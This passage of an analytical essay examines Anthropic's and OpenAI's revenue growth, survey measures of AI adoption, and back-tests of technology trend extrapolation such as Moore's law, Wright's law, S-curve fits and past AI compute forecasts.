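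No earlier company seems to have grown as fast as Anthropic at its size. Axios' *Anthropic's unprecedented growth* found no comparable case in technology, oil or wartime manufacturing, leaving out growth through acquisitions. By its account, the previous record holder was Google, whose revenue grew from about $400 million in 2002 to $6 billion in 2005, or roughly 2.5-fold a year. Anthropic took three years to reach $1 billion in revenue, compared with a decade for Snowflake, a data-storage company that investors treated as a model of fast growth.

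### Run-rate revenue and revenue earned

Anthropic calculates its revenue run rate by multiplying what customers paid for usage over the last 28 days by 13, then adding monthly subscription fees multiplied by 12. Ehsan (2026) explains this method in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion Run*, based on the company's stock-market filing. One busy month therefore raises the annual figure. The total can also include payments from customers whom Anthropic later finds breaking its usage policies.

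For a growing company, the run rate always exceeds the revenue of the past year. Suppose sales rise 21 percent a month, which is tenfold a year, and reach $100 million in December. The run rate is then $1.2 billion, but January's sales were about $12 million and the year's total is about $515 million, less than half the run rate.

Anthropic's own figures for 2025 show a similar gap. The table's figures for revenue earned in each full year come from Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses and $131.7 billion cash*.

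| Period | Run rate at end | Revenue earned | Growth in revenue earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $100 million | $41 million | |
| 2024 | $1 billion | $386 million | 9.4× |
| 2025 | $9–10 billion | $4.6 billion | 11.9× |
| January–September 2026 | $71 billion | $33.2 billion | 13× (on the same months of 2025) |

The growth rate is about the same in both columns, so the run-rate method does not produce the tenfold pattern. The revenue column is the better one for comparing Anthropic with an older company.

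Annualised growth rates cause more confusion than run rates do. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic grew 80-fold in a single quarter*, reports Amodei's remark that revenue and usage had grown 80-fold in the first quarter "on an annualized basis", a qualification the headline omits. Tripling every quarter for a year gives 81-fold growth, so Amodei was describing roughly a tripling in one quarter. Revenue earned rose by 132 percent in the quarter, which is less than a tripling, according to Income Magazine's *Anthropic raportează venituri trimestriale de 17 miliarde de dolari, dar şi pierderi*.

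### Anthropic and OpenAI combined

Anthropic grew partly by taking sales from OpenAI, which was much larger until 2026, and those sales did not add to the industry's total. Epoch AI calculated that since each company first reached $1 billion in revenue, Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year and OpenAI's 3.4-fold.

*An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) removes this effect by adding the two companies' revenue together. The last row of the table extends that series with Anthropic's run rate of $81 billion at the end of October and OpenAI's of about $50 billion in the autumn.

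| Date | Combined run rate | Growth since previous row, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2024 | $2.1 billion | |
| Start of 2025 | $6.5 billion | 3.1× |
| Start of 2026 | $30 billion | 4.7× |
| August 2026 | $105 billion | 7.5× |
| End of October 2026 | $131 billion | 2.4–2.9× |

The two companies' combined revenue rose 50-fold from the start of 2024 to August 2026, which is about 4.5-fold a year or tenfold every 18 months. That fits the looser version of the growth claim, tenfold every year or two, but revenue did not grow tenfold in 2024 or 2025, nor at a tenfold annual pace in any period since. Even at threefold a year, though, it would match the size of today's world economy in about six years.

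Smaller AI startups had too little revenue for Anthropic and OpenAI to have grown mainly by taking it. The Decoder reports an analysis of 34 leading AI startups whose combined revenue rose 112 percent in six months, to nearly $80 billion a year. Anthropic and OpenAI earned 89 percent of that total. In Epoch AI's newsletter, Stewart reports that six of the leading Chinese companies together earn about a tenth as much from AI as the two American firms.

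Adding the two companies' figures is not entirely sound, because they record sales through cloud platforms differently. Anthropic records the full price the customer pays, while OpenAI records only the share that the cloud company passes on. This inflates the combined total. It also inflates the total's growth, because Anthropic's share rose from about 15 percent at the start of 2025 to more than 60 percent in August 2026, but the effect on growth is modest. Even if cloud companies kept a fifth of all Anthropic's reported revenue, the total would have grown about 14.6-fold over that period instead of 16-fold.

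Anthropic told investors that 5 to 7 percent of its revenue came from other AI developers doing distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's revenue rises 45% to $16.8 billion in Q3 ahead of IPO*. *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic's business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026) reports that five customers supplied about a quarter of the company's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Many customers can cut their spending at any time.

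### The slowdown since the summer

Anthropic earned $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, $11.6 billion in the second and $17 billion in the third. Quarterly growth fell from 144 percent in the second quarter to 47 percent in the third. Even at 47 percent a quarter, revenue would grow 4.7-fold in a year and tenfold in 18 months. Digitec's *Anthropic's Q3 figures show a slowdown in growth* projects total revenue of $200 billion over the next four quarters if that rate holds, but describes a further slowdown as likely.

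Quarterly totals lag behind current growth, because part of the third quarter's increase over the second came from growth in May and June. The run rate is more current and shows a sharper slowdown. It rose only 9 percent in August and September together, from $65 billion to $71 billion, then 14 percent in October alone. Anthropic warned in its filing that run-rate growth would slow, possibly sharply.

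2026 may still be a fourth year of tenfold revenue growth for Anthropic. The company started the year at about $9 billion, so it needs about $90 billion by the end of December, 11 percent more than it had at the end of October. But most of the increase came before August, which a yearly total doesn't show.

OpenAI's revenue rose nearly 50 percent to $10 billion in the third quarter, almost three times the figure of a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*. But its run rate at the end of November was about $50 billion, the same as two months before and nearly 20 percent below the company's own forecast. These figures come from unnamed sources in a Wall Street Journal article, which appears in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*.

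The OpenAI figure is less certain than Anthropic's. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported for Axios in September that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was nearing $70 billion. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, later said it was close to $50 billion at the end of that month, which fits better with quarterly revenue of $10 billion. The company would not explain its method to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut*. The two figures differ by about $20 billion, nearly as much as the combined total has grown since August.

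Several things could have slowed Anthropic's growth. It says it cut back distillation in the third quarter, and both companies lowered their prices. Meta and Microsoft, two of its big customers, have been moving work to their own AI tools. Matt Murphy is a partner at Menlo Ventures, an early investor in Anthropic whose stake is worth about $14 billion. He argues that the market is short of computing power, not of demand or better models. That was plausible in the spring, when Anthropic had to restrict Claude Code's users, but it fits less well with the price cuts, since a company that cannot serve all its customers has little reason to charge them less.

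Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* raises the possibility that demand for Claude Code is close to saturation. If so, Anthropic could struggle to pay for the computing power it has ordered. Amodei had told Patel in their interview that the company could go bankrupt if it bought enough computing power for tenfold growth and then grew more slowly, as Fortune (2026) reported in February.

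### One jump or a series of steps

You and Bye offer two explanations for the acceleration in early 2026. The first is that it was a one-time jump. Coding agents became good enough for everyday professional work around the time Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, and companies rushed to buy them. ChatGPT and GPT-4 had caused a similar jump at OpenAI, from revenue of $28 million in 2022, most of it earned before ChatGPT existed, to a run rate of $1 billion in 2023. Growth then slowed to about threefold in 2024. Growth in revenue from coding agents could slow in the same way.

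On the second reading, each new level of capability starts its own S-curve. Coding agents started one, and later models that can run large projects or do most office work would start others, each with new customers and uses. Revenue would then keep growing quickly as long as the models keep improving. This is the stacked S-curve argument applied to a few years instead of a few decades, and it has the same weakness, which is that nobody knows how many curves remain.

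Both readings predict fast growth in the first half of 2026 and some slowing afterwards, so the figures so far cannot show which is right. A breakdown of revenue by the kind of work customers pay for would be better evidence. If growth continues in law, finance or customer service after coding levels off, a new curve has started. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* reports that more than half of the customers worth at least $100,000 a year used both Anthropic's developer platform and one of its own applications in the third quarter, up from about 30 percent at the end of 2025. This may be a sign that use is broadening, but Claude Code is one of those applications, so the change may only mean more coding.

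El Cronista's *Anthropic Goes Public* reports that more than 80 percent of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue came from models less than six months old. This figure does not by itself support the second reading, because customers tend to switch to the newest model when it appears. If a firm spends $50,000 a month on an old model and then the same amount on its successor, all of its spending counts as revenue from new models, although it has not grown. Supporting the second reading would require showing that the same customers spend more in total after a release than before it, and for how long.

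Existing customers are spending more. Anthropic reported net revenue retention of about 900 percent, meaning customers from a year earlier now spend roughly nine times as much. Total revenue over the past twelve months grew about 13-fold. If both figures use the same periods, existing customers account for about two-thirds of the increase and new ones for the rest. If the product were only reaching more buyers, new customers would account for most of the increase. But a company that tried Claude Code with ten programmers and then bought it for a thousand also counts as an existing customer, so some of this growth still comes from more people using the product.

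OpenAI's sales surged after it launched GPT-6 in September and stalled after it released GPT-6.2, which some early users disliked. This fits the idea that revenue follows real improvements, but two releases by one company are weak evidence, and customers disappointed with GPT-6.2 could easily have switched to Anthropic or Google.

The slowdown somewhat supports the first reading, because capability kept rising through the autumn while combined revenue grew less than half as fast as before. The evidence is weak, since an earlier slowdown reversed. Epoch AI noticed early in 2026 that Anthropic's growth had slowed from tenfold to sevenfold a year since July 2025, and the company then tripled its run rate in one quarter.

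The next year should be more informative. You and Bye ask whether the two companies can triple their revenue again, to more than $300 billion by August 2027. To get there from $131 billion at the end of October, they would have to grow about threefold a year, slightly faster than they have since August. The second reading would gain support if growth sped up again after a clear advance outside coding, and would be hard to maintain if growth kept slowing while models kept improving.

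### What surveys of AI use measure

The number of people who use AI has grown much more slowly than revenue. The polling company Gallup asks employed Americans how often they use AI in their role. In February 2026, 50 percent answered "a few times a year" or more often, according to The Common Sense's *Half Of US Workers Now Use AI At Work* (2026). The figure was 21 percent in mid-2023, according to Tech Newsday's *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce as daily adoption hits record*. It therefore rose 2.4-fold in under three years, and can at most double from here.

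The half of workers counted as using AI includes people who asked a chatbot only a few questions last year. Only 28 percent of workers used AI at least a few times a week, and 13 percent used it daily.

Surveys of businesses can give much lower figures. In September 2023, a few months after Gallup's 21 percent, the US Census Bureau found that 3.7 percent of firms had used AI to produce goods or services in the previous two weeks. The Census question covered a shorter period and a narrower purpose, and the survey counted each firm equally, whatever its size. It also relied on one person's knowledge of what everyone at the firm was doing. Neither figure was wrong, but an analyst who measured growth from the Census figure to a later Gallup figure would mistakenly find a tenfold rise.

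Small differences in wording affect survey results. Ipsos (2026), which runs polls with Epoch AI, first asks people which AI services on a list they have used, and seeing the list can remind them of products they would otherwise forget. Epoch AI found in March 2026 that half of employed AI users used it for work, and compared this with an earlier Pew Research Center finding that about one in five workers used AI on the job. Epoch AI cautions that the two figures are not directly comparable. The first is a share of AI users, and the second is a share of all workers. If 60 percent of workers used AI for any purpose, half of them would be 30 percent of all workers.

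Frequency of use is probably better to track, because it still has room to grow. In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), 24 percent of American adults used chatbots daily in February, including about a third of those aged 30 to 49 but only 7 percent of those aged 65 or more. NORC (2026), a research organisation at the University of Chicago, found that daily use in people's personal lives rose from 15 percent in April 2025 to 21 percent that November. At that pace daily use would double in about 14 months, but from 21 percent it could double only twice, to 84 percent.

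Chatbot use is higher in many other countries than in the United States. Google's *From experimental to essential* (2026) reports an Ipsos survey in which use rose between 2023 and 2025 from 20 to 40 percent in the United States, from 34 to 57 percent in Europe and from 47 to 74 percent in emerging markets. The share doubled in the United States, where it started lowest, and rose about 1.6-fold in emerging markets, where it started highest, as expected if all three are on S-curves with the same ceiling.

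### Comparison with PCs and the internet

The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming made the best-known comparison with earlier technologies in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024). They surveyed Americans aged 18 to 64 nationwide, with questions modelled on those the government asked about computers in the 1980s. Nearly 40 percent had used generative AI by late 2024, two years after ChatGPT appeared. The internet had reached about 20 percent two years after it opened to commercial traffic, and the PC about 20 percent three years after IBM launched its first model.

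The gap was smaller at work, where generative AI had spread about as fast as the PC. A chatbot is also far easier to adopt than a PC was in 1984, when one cost a household thousands of dollars. ChatGPT is free and runs on a phone most people already own. A fairer comparison might be with other free services on existing devices, such as web search or social media, and AI's lead over those would probably be smaller.

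Fast adoption is also weak evidence of how large a wave will become. Two technologies can both level off at 90 percent of adults, one after eight years and the other after twenty-five. A high early growth rate may just mean that a technology will run out of new users sooner.

### The ceiling on the number of users

ChatGPT already has too many users for their number to grow tenfold again. OpenAI told investors in November that about 100 million customers pay for it, or 8.5 percent of those who use it each week, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). That implies about 1.2 billion weekly users. Even if everyone alive used ChatGPT every week, that number would rise less than sevenfold.

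ChatGPT's user growth is already slowing. By OpenAI's figures, weekly users rose from about 500 million in spring 2025 to 800 million that October, a 1.6-fold increase in about half a year. In the 13 months since, they have grown only about 1.5-fold. OpenAI's annualized revenue was $13 billion in August 2025, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI's revenue has been growing 3x a year since 2024* (2025), and has nearly quadrupled since. Most of the revenue increase therefore came from more revenue per user.

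The number of paying customers has more room to grow. It could rise tenfold without any new users, but 85 percent of ChatGPT's current users would then have to pay for a service that most of them now get free.

Growth is more likely to come from each customer using much more. Anthropic overtook OpenAI in revenue with far fewer users because its customers are mainly businesses, and a business can keep increasing its use long after every employee has an account. In early 2024, about a dozen of its customers were spending at a rate of more than $1 million a year, and two years later over 500 were. A programmer who used to ask a chatbot twenty questions a day might now leave several agents running all afternoon, which takes far more computing and costs far more, but would still count as one daily user in a survey.

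Software agents could eventually make AI use independent of population. Stewart describes an estimate by Jason Li of Epoch AI that the AI chips shipped through 2027 could run 30 to 170 million agents at once on the most capable models. Because agents can run around the clock, they could work as many hours a week as 140 to 720 million full-time employees. With cheaper models, the same chips could run almost 2 billion agents.

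These are estimates of capacity, and Li leaves open whether anyone will want so many agents. But they allow a rough check on whether revenue could rise tenfold again. Ten times the combined run rate of $131 billion is $1.3 trillion a year. If 170 million agents brought in all of it, each would need to bring in about $7,700 a year, or 88 cents for every hour it ran. With 30 million agents, the figure is about $44,000 a year, or $5 an hour. Businesses pay people far more than that for useful work, so these prices are not absurd. It would be harder for customers to find enough paid work to keep tens of millions of agents busy day and night.

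## Statistical tests of extrapolating technology trends

Anyone who expects AI revenue, devices or investment to keep growing tenfold is extending a past trend. Researchers have measured how well this works for other technologies, mostly with back-tests, in which the analyst picks a past date, makes a forecast using only the data available then, and compares it with what followed. Extrapolation does better in these tests than a sceptic might expect, but nearly all of them concern the cost of making one unit rather than the size of a market.

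### Back-tests of Moore's law and Wright's law

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, collected yearly cost and production figures for 62 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, aluminium and beer. Each series covered 10 to 39 years. They used the data to compare six rules for forecasting costs, of which two are well known. Moore's law, in its general form, holds that cost falls by the same percentage every year. Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed for aircraft in 1936, holds that cost falls by the same percentage every time cumulative production doubles. As formulas, with *B*, *m* and *w* as constants:

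- Moore's law: cost = *B* × e^(−*m* × time)
- Wright's law: cost = *B* × (cumulative production)^(−*w*)

The other four rules were variants, such as one that used the current year's production instead of the cumulative total. For each technology, Nagy and colleagues fitted each rule to the data before a chosen date and forecast every later year, then repeated this with different dates. Wright's law forecast best, and Moore's law was close behind. A rule that combined the two fitted past data well but forecast so badly that the researchers dropped it from the final comparison. That left 37,745 forecast errors to analyse.

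The errors were moderate, with a typical forecast wrong by a factor of about 1.5 after ten years and nearly 3 after twenty. These factors follow from the error measure Nagy and colleagues used, the square root of the absolute difference between the base-10 logarithms of the actual and forecast costs, which started at 0.16 to 0.19 and grew by about 0.025 a year.

Moore's law and Wright's law perform similarly because production usually grows exponentially. If cumulative production doubles every three years and each doubling cuts the cost by 20 percent, the cost falls 20 percent every three years, which also fits Moore's law. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that when one law's forecast is wrong, the other's is usually wrong in the same direction and by a similar amount.

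Moore's law and Wright's law would give different forecasts if production stopped growing exponentially, but Nagy and colleagues had too few such cases to test this. The difference could matter a great deal if an investment crash led companies to build far less. Under Moore's law, costs would keep falling at the old rate, while under Wright's law they would fall more slowly. An investor who expects AI to keep getting cheaper at the same pace through a slump is relying on Moore's law in conditions where the back-tests provide the least evidence.

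No single rule forecasts best for every technology. The review *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024) describes a study of passenger aircraft in which a model of interacting technologies, adapted from predator-prey ecology, forecast performance better than Moore's law or S-curves.

### How to put a margin of error on a trend

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how wrong a forecast from Moore's law is likely to be. Their model describes the natural logarithm of a technology's cost, *y*, as a random walk with drift:

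*y* this year = *y* last year + *μ* + a random shock

The drift *μ* is the average yearly change, which is negative for a technology that is getting cheaper. The shocks average zero and have a standard deviation of *σ*. Each shock is permanent, so a shortage of materials that raises the cost by 10 percent this year also raises the expected cost in every later year by 10 percent. The older method of fitting a straight line through the logarithms assumes instead that costs return to the line.

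To make a forecast, an analyst averages the last *m* yearly changes to estimate the drift. The analyst then starts from the latest cost and applies this drift for *τ* years. The forecast can go wrong for two reasons:

- New shocks will occur. Each adds *σ*² to the variance (the square of the standard deviation), so *τ* years of shocks add *τσ*².
- The estimated drift is itself slightly wrong. An average of *m* changes has a variance of *σ*²/*m*. The forecast repeats the same mistake in each of *τ* years, which multiplies that variance by *τ*².

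Together these give the variance of the forecast error:

variance = *σ*² × (*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)

The two terms are equal when the forecast covers as long a period as the data. Beyond that, the error in the drift matters more than new shocks. The analyst also has to estimate *σ* from the same data, so the errors follow Student's *t* distribution, under which large errors are more likely than under the normal distribution. The difference is small with thirty observations but large with four.

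Farmer and Lafond applied the method to solar modules, which cost $0.82 per watt in 2013. They had 33 yearly changes, with an average drift of −0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.15. The central forecast for 2023, ten years ahead, is $0.82 × e^(−1), or $0.30. The variance is 0.15² × (10 + 100/33), or 0.29, and its square root is 0.54. A 95 percent interval extends 1.96 times that distance on either side, a factor of 2.9, so it runs from $0.10 to $0.87.

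This interval is too narrow. Farmer and Lafond back-tested the formula with more than 6,000 forecasts, each based on five yearly changes and reaching up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with the horizon as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. This is probably because shocks are correlated, so one unusually good year tends to follow another. Their corrected formula widens the solar interval for 2023 to between $0.07 and $1.25.

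Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026), in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, put the actual 2023 cost at $260 per kilowatt in 2020 dollars, or about $0.23 per watt in 2013 dollars. That is a little over a fifth below the central forecast and well inside both intervals. The forecast was good, although an interval that runs from a 91 percent fall to a 50 percent rise would contain most plausible outcomes.

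These back-tests are imperfect guides to AI. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement, including nuclear electricity and crude oil. A forecaster at the start could not have known which ones to leave out. Of the 53 remaining technologies, they classed 39 as chemicals, a group that includes metals. They also took most of their data from the database that Nagy and colleagues had used, so the two studies are not independent.

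None of the 53 technologies improved nearly as fast as AI. The fastest, DNA sequencing, became about 2.3 times cheaper each year, while Epoch AI estimates that a fixed level of AI performance becomes 13 times cheaper each year. Farmer and Lafond found that faster-improving technologies also had larger shocks, so the AI trend is probably less predictable than the solar module trend.

### Trends that last because effort grows

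A steady trend can depend on ever more people working to maintain it. The best-known example is the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip every two years. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) calculated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that this doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research effort grew by about 6 or 7 percent a year, while each researcher's contribution to the growth rate fell to less than an eighteenth of its earlier level. They found the same pattern in many other industries and products.

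Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects to the word "harder". By its count, chips had become about 32 million times denser, so it finds it unsurprising that doubling their density takes more people than it did in 1970. It argues that economists treat exponential growth as normal mainly because the models are easy to write down. The objection is reasonable, but it strengthens the warning for forecasters. If constant percentage growth is not the default, it will continue only as long as someone keeps funding it.

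A back-test cannot easily reveal that a trend depends on rising effort. If effort rose throughout the period covered by the data, a forecaster who ignored it would still have done well, and would fail only when effort stopped rising. The same problem applies to frontier AI training, where developers have achieved much of the growth in computing power by spending several times more each year. The regularity of the past trend does not show how long they can keep increasing their spending at that rate.

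### Falling costs do not guarantee a larger market

The money claim concerns total spending, so an analyst needs to forecast the quantity sold as well as the price. Nagy and colleagues reported that solar production was doubling about every three years, or growing 26 percent a year. If prices fall by about 10 percent a year, yearly spending grows by about 14 percent and takes nearly 18 years to rise tenfold. But if production levels off and prices keep falling at that rate, yearly spending halves about every seven years.

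Production has to level off eventually. Baumgärtner and Farmer calculate that if solar and wind power kept spreading at their current exponential rates, they would supply all the world's useful energy by around 2036. They still expect solar electricity to become much cheaper, reaching about $8 per megawatt-hour by 2050 if Moore's law holds, or $12 to $15 if Wright's law holds and deployment slows. Farmer and Lafond had noted earlier that production seems more likely than cost to depart from an exponential path. They had no tested margin of error for production, so total spending has none either.

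A product's falling cost can level off if part of that cost does not fall. Wind turbines have become about 4 percent cheaper each year since 1980, but the other costs of building a wind farm, such as installation and permits, show no lasting decline in almost three decades of data. Baumgärtner and Farmer therefore expect the cost of wind power to approach a floor of about $35 per megawatt-hour. The same could happen with AI services. If a legal review costs $10 in computing and $10 for a lawyer to check the result, a 13-fold fall in the price of computing cuts the total from $20 to about $10.77, and further falls can save at most another 77 cents.

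### Why early growth cannot reveal the ceiling

Forecasters who expect growth to level off usually fit a logistic curve, the standard formula for an S-curve:

*N*(*t*) = *K* / (1 + e^(−*r*(*t* − *t*₀)))

Here *N* is the number of users or devices at time *t*, *K* is the ceiling, *r* is the early growth rate, and *t*₀ is the midpoint, when the count reaches half the ceiling. Long before the midpoint, the exponential term in the denominator is much larger than 1, so the formula is almost the same as:

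*N*(*t*) ≈ *K* × e^(−*r* × *t*₀) × e^(*r* × *t*)

This is exponential growth. The ceiling, *K*, appears only in the product *K* × e^(−*r* × *t*₀), so early data can be used to estimate the product but not *K*. A ceiling ten times higher with a later midpoint gives practically the same early curve.

The table shows two products that both start by doubling every year. One has a ceiling of 100 million users and reaches its midpoint in year 10. The other has a ceiling of 1 billion and reaches its midpoint about three years and four months later.

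| Year | Users if the ceiling is 100 million | Users if the ceiling is 1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.098 million | 0.098 million |
| 3 | 0.78 million | 0.78 million |
| 5 | 3.0 million | 3.1 million |
| 7 | 11 million | 12 million |
| 10 | 50 million | 91 million |
| 15 | 97 million | 762 million |

In year 5 the counts differ by less than 3 percent, far too little for a typical user survey to detect, but the ceilings differ by a factor of ten. Fast early growth is therefore consistent with both a wave that only matches the last one and a wave that is ten times larger.

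More data help, but slowly. Debecker and Modis (1994), in *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, fitted about 35,000 logistic curves to simulated data in which they knew the true ceiling. If the data covered at least half of the curve and each point was accurate to within 10 percent, the estimated ceiling was within 20 percent of the true one with 90 percent confidence. (In Modis (2007), in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, the confidence level for a similar case is 95 percent.)

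That accuracy is useful, but it comes late, and a forecaster who does not know the ceiling cannot be sure that the data cover half of the curve. *Beyond S-curves* (2022) describes the same dilemma, in which the fit is too uncertain to be useful early in a technology's life and becomes reliable only when most of the development is over. The simulations also assumed that growth was logistic, and a forecaster working with real data has to guess that too. Epidemiologists face a similar problem. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020) concluded in *Predictability* that nobody can calculate the turning point of an epidemic with certainty before it arrives.

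Fitted S-curves also tend to level off too early. Modis, who had fitted 15,000 to 20,000 of them, warned that every fitting program is biased towards a low ceiling, and that noisy data make the bias worse. Modis tried to correct for this by making several fits and keeping the one with the highest plausible ceiling, but a forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates still proved 18 percent too low ten years later. This bias should make sceptics careful about announcing that AI has reached its turning point. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted an S-curve to METR's time horizons and placed the turning point in June 2025. But the exponential rise continued until at least May 2026, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026).

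S-curve theory allows one curve to follow another, as the stacked version of the tenfold claim requires. Modis calculates that the succession is smoothest when the new curve is 3 percent complete as the old one reaches about 90 percent. This rule concerns timing and doesn't constrain the height of the next curve, so it is no basis for the factor of ten.

### The prediction interval for the next wave

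The tenfold claim also requires regular steps, which a long-run trend can't guarantee. M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, studied 1.74 million records of electronic components and found that progress came in bursts. For 29 measures of performance, such as the speed of memory chips, they defined a substantial advance as a year in which the best products improved by more than about 26 percent. In 78 percent of cases, the advance lasted only one year. When they tried to forecast advances in 204 measures, adding data on competition and the mix of products on sale did not improve on forecasts from the past record alone.

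Jumps are therefore common in technology, which fits the idea of waves, but their size and timing are hard to predict. Farmer and Lafond's formula can show how well the size of the next wave can be predicted from four past ones.

The device counts examined earlier, from mainframes to mobile devices, give wave ratios of 10, 30, 3.3 and 4. Treat each wave as one step of a random walk, so that the logarithm of each ratio is one observed change. There are four observations (*m* = 4), and the forecast looks one step ahead (*τ* = 1). The calculation goes as follows:

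1. The base-10 logarithms of the ratios are 1.00, 1.48, 0.52 and 0.60. Their mean is 0.90, which corresponds to a ratio of about 8.
2. Their standard deviation is 0.44.
3. The formula multiplies the variance by 1 + 1/4, so the standard deviation of the forecast error is 0.44 × √1.25, or 0.49.
4. With four observations, the *t* distribution has three degrees of freedom, and a 95 percent interval extends 3.18 standard deviations each way. That is 1.56 in logarithms, or a factor of 36.
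5. The interval therefore runs from −0.66 to 2.46 in logarithms, which is a ratio between about 0.2 and 290.

Starting from 4 billion mobile devices, the next wave could have anywhere from 0.9 billion to more than a trillion devices. Tenfold growth falls within this interval, but so do growth factors of one, three and a hundred. The data are therefore consistent with the tenfold claim, but also with almost any other claim about the next wave's size.

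Under the model, there is an even chance that the next wave will be between 3.4 and 19 times as large as the last, and about an 8 percent chance that it will be smaller. If "about ten" means a ratio between five and twenty, the probability is about 41 percent. On a looser reading, from 3.2 to 32, it is about 61 percent. Ten is therefore a sensible central guess for device counts, but the next ratio is more likely to fall outside the stricter range than inside it.

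Much of the interval's width comes from the small sample, but not all of it. Even if the true mean and standard deviation were known and equalled the estimates from these four ratios, the interval would still run from 1.1 to 57, because past waves varied so much in size.

The calculation also assumes that the counts are accurate, that they measure the same thing in every era, and that each ratio is an independent draw from one unchanging log-normal distribution (one in which the logarithms follow a bell curve). These assumptions are all doubtful. Nagy and colleagues would have excluded this series from their database, because they required at least ten consecutive years of data and a unit that kept its function, while the device series switches between counting machines and counting people. The ratios are not independent, because a higher PC count raises one and lowers the next. If the decline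 from the two earlier ratios to the two later ones is real, the next ratio is likely to be lower than the model predicts.

The result is also sensitive to the choice of dates and measures. The table repeats the calculation with other ratios from earlier sections.

| Measure | Ratios | Average ratio | 95% interval for the next ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devices and users, PC count for 2000 | 10, 30, 3.3, 4 | 8 | 0.2 to 290 |
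| Devices and users, PC count for 1993 | 10, 10, 10, 4 | 8 | 1.6 to 41 |
| Market value (Fundrise) | 3.5, 3.4, 3 | 3.3 | 2.2 to 5.0 |
| Investment as a share of GDP, completed American booms | 3.4, 0.2, 2.3, 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.02 to 82 |

Changing the date of the PC count from 2000 to 1993 makes the interval much narrower, although the average stays the same. An analyst who chooses the date after seeing the ratios can therefore make the series look more predictable than it is.

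Only the market-value interval excludes ten. Taken at face value, it is evidence against a tenfold step in the money claim, but it is probably too narrow because it depends on Fundrise's projected figure for cloud and its choice of years. The interval for investment as a share of GDP is very wide. The average ratio is close to one, but the booms differed so much that the interval for the next one runs from a fiftieth to eighty times the size of the last.

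## How past forecasts of AI growth turned out

The record for testing extrapolations in AI is short, but since 2018 researchers have published enough dated trends and forecasts to compare with what happened. Extending one well-known trend line would have overestimated the largest training run of 2025 about 900-fold. By contrast, skilled forecasters gave a 2 percent chance to a mathematical achievement that AI reached three years later.

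### The 3.4-month doubling time

OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, a May 2018 analysis usually called "AI and Compute", reported the steepest of the well-known trends. The computing used in the largest training runs rose 300,000-fold between AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition model, and AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 Go-playing program. It doubled every 3.4 months, which is 11.5-fold growth a year. OpenAI rounded the yearly figure to ten.

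OpenAI thought the trend could continue for several more years. Most of the growth had come from researchers using more chips at once. The largest training runs used hardware worth only a few million dollars, while the world spent $1 trillion a year on hardware. But OpenAI warned that a past trend cannot show how long it will last. In a later addendum, it extended the data back to 1959 and found that the computing used to train AI had doubled only about every two years before 2012, with little sign of the AI winters. The fast trend therefore rested on less than six years of data.

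OpenAI had measured those years correctly. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) used data on 123 models and found a doubling time of 3.7 months for the same years, but about six months for 2010 to 2022 as a whole.

Sevilla and colleagues favor the explanation that large companies suddenly began to spend far more on a few flagship projects. AlphaGo Zero cost perhaps $35 million to train, while GPT-3, three years later, cost about $4.6 million and used only 1.5 times as much computing. OpenAI's series happened to end just after this jump in budgets, so a one-time increase looked like a faster growth rate. The researchers therefore treated the flagship models as a separate group, whose computing doubled only every 9.9 months.

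The table extends three growth rates to mid-2025, when xAI released Grok 4. Training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 operations. The first row continues OpenAI's original line. The other two start from 8 × 10^23 operations in early 2022, where the flagship trend ends.

| Trend | Growth per year | Largest run expected in mid-2025 | Compared with Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2012–2018 | 11.5× | 4.5 × 10^29 | 900 times too high |
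| Sevilla and colleagues, flagship models, 2015–2022 | 2.3× | 1.4 × 10^25 | 35 times too low |
| Sevilla and colleagues, other models, 2010–2022 | 4.3× | 1.2 × 10^26 | 4 times too low |

The rate that came closest was based on 72 models over twelve years, while the flagship rate was based on only 16 models over six years. Sevilla and colleagues cautioned that the apparent slowdown might be noise. Farmer and Lafond's formula also gives trends from short series a wider margin of error.

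### The prediction that training would become unaffordable

Within two months, Carey (2018) argued in *Interpreting AI compute trends* that OpenAI's trend could not last because experiments growing this fast would soon cost too much. Lohn and Musser (2022) give the fullest version of this argument in *AI and Compute*, a paper from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University.

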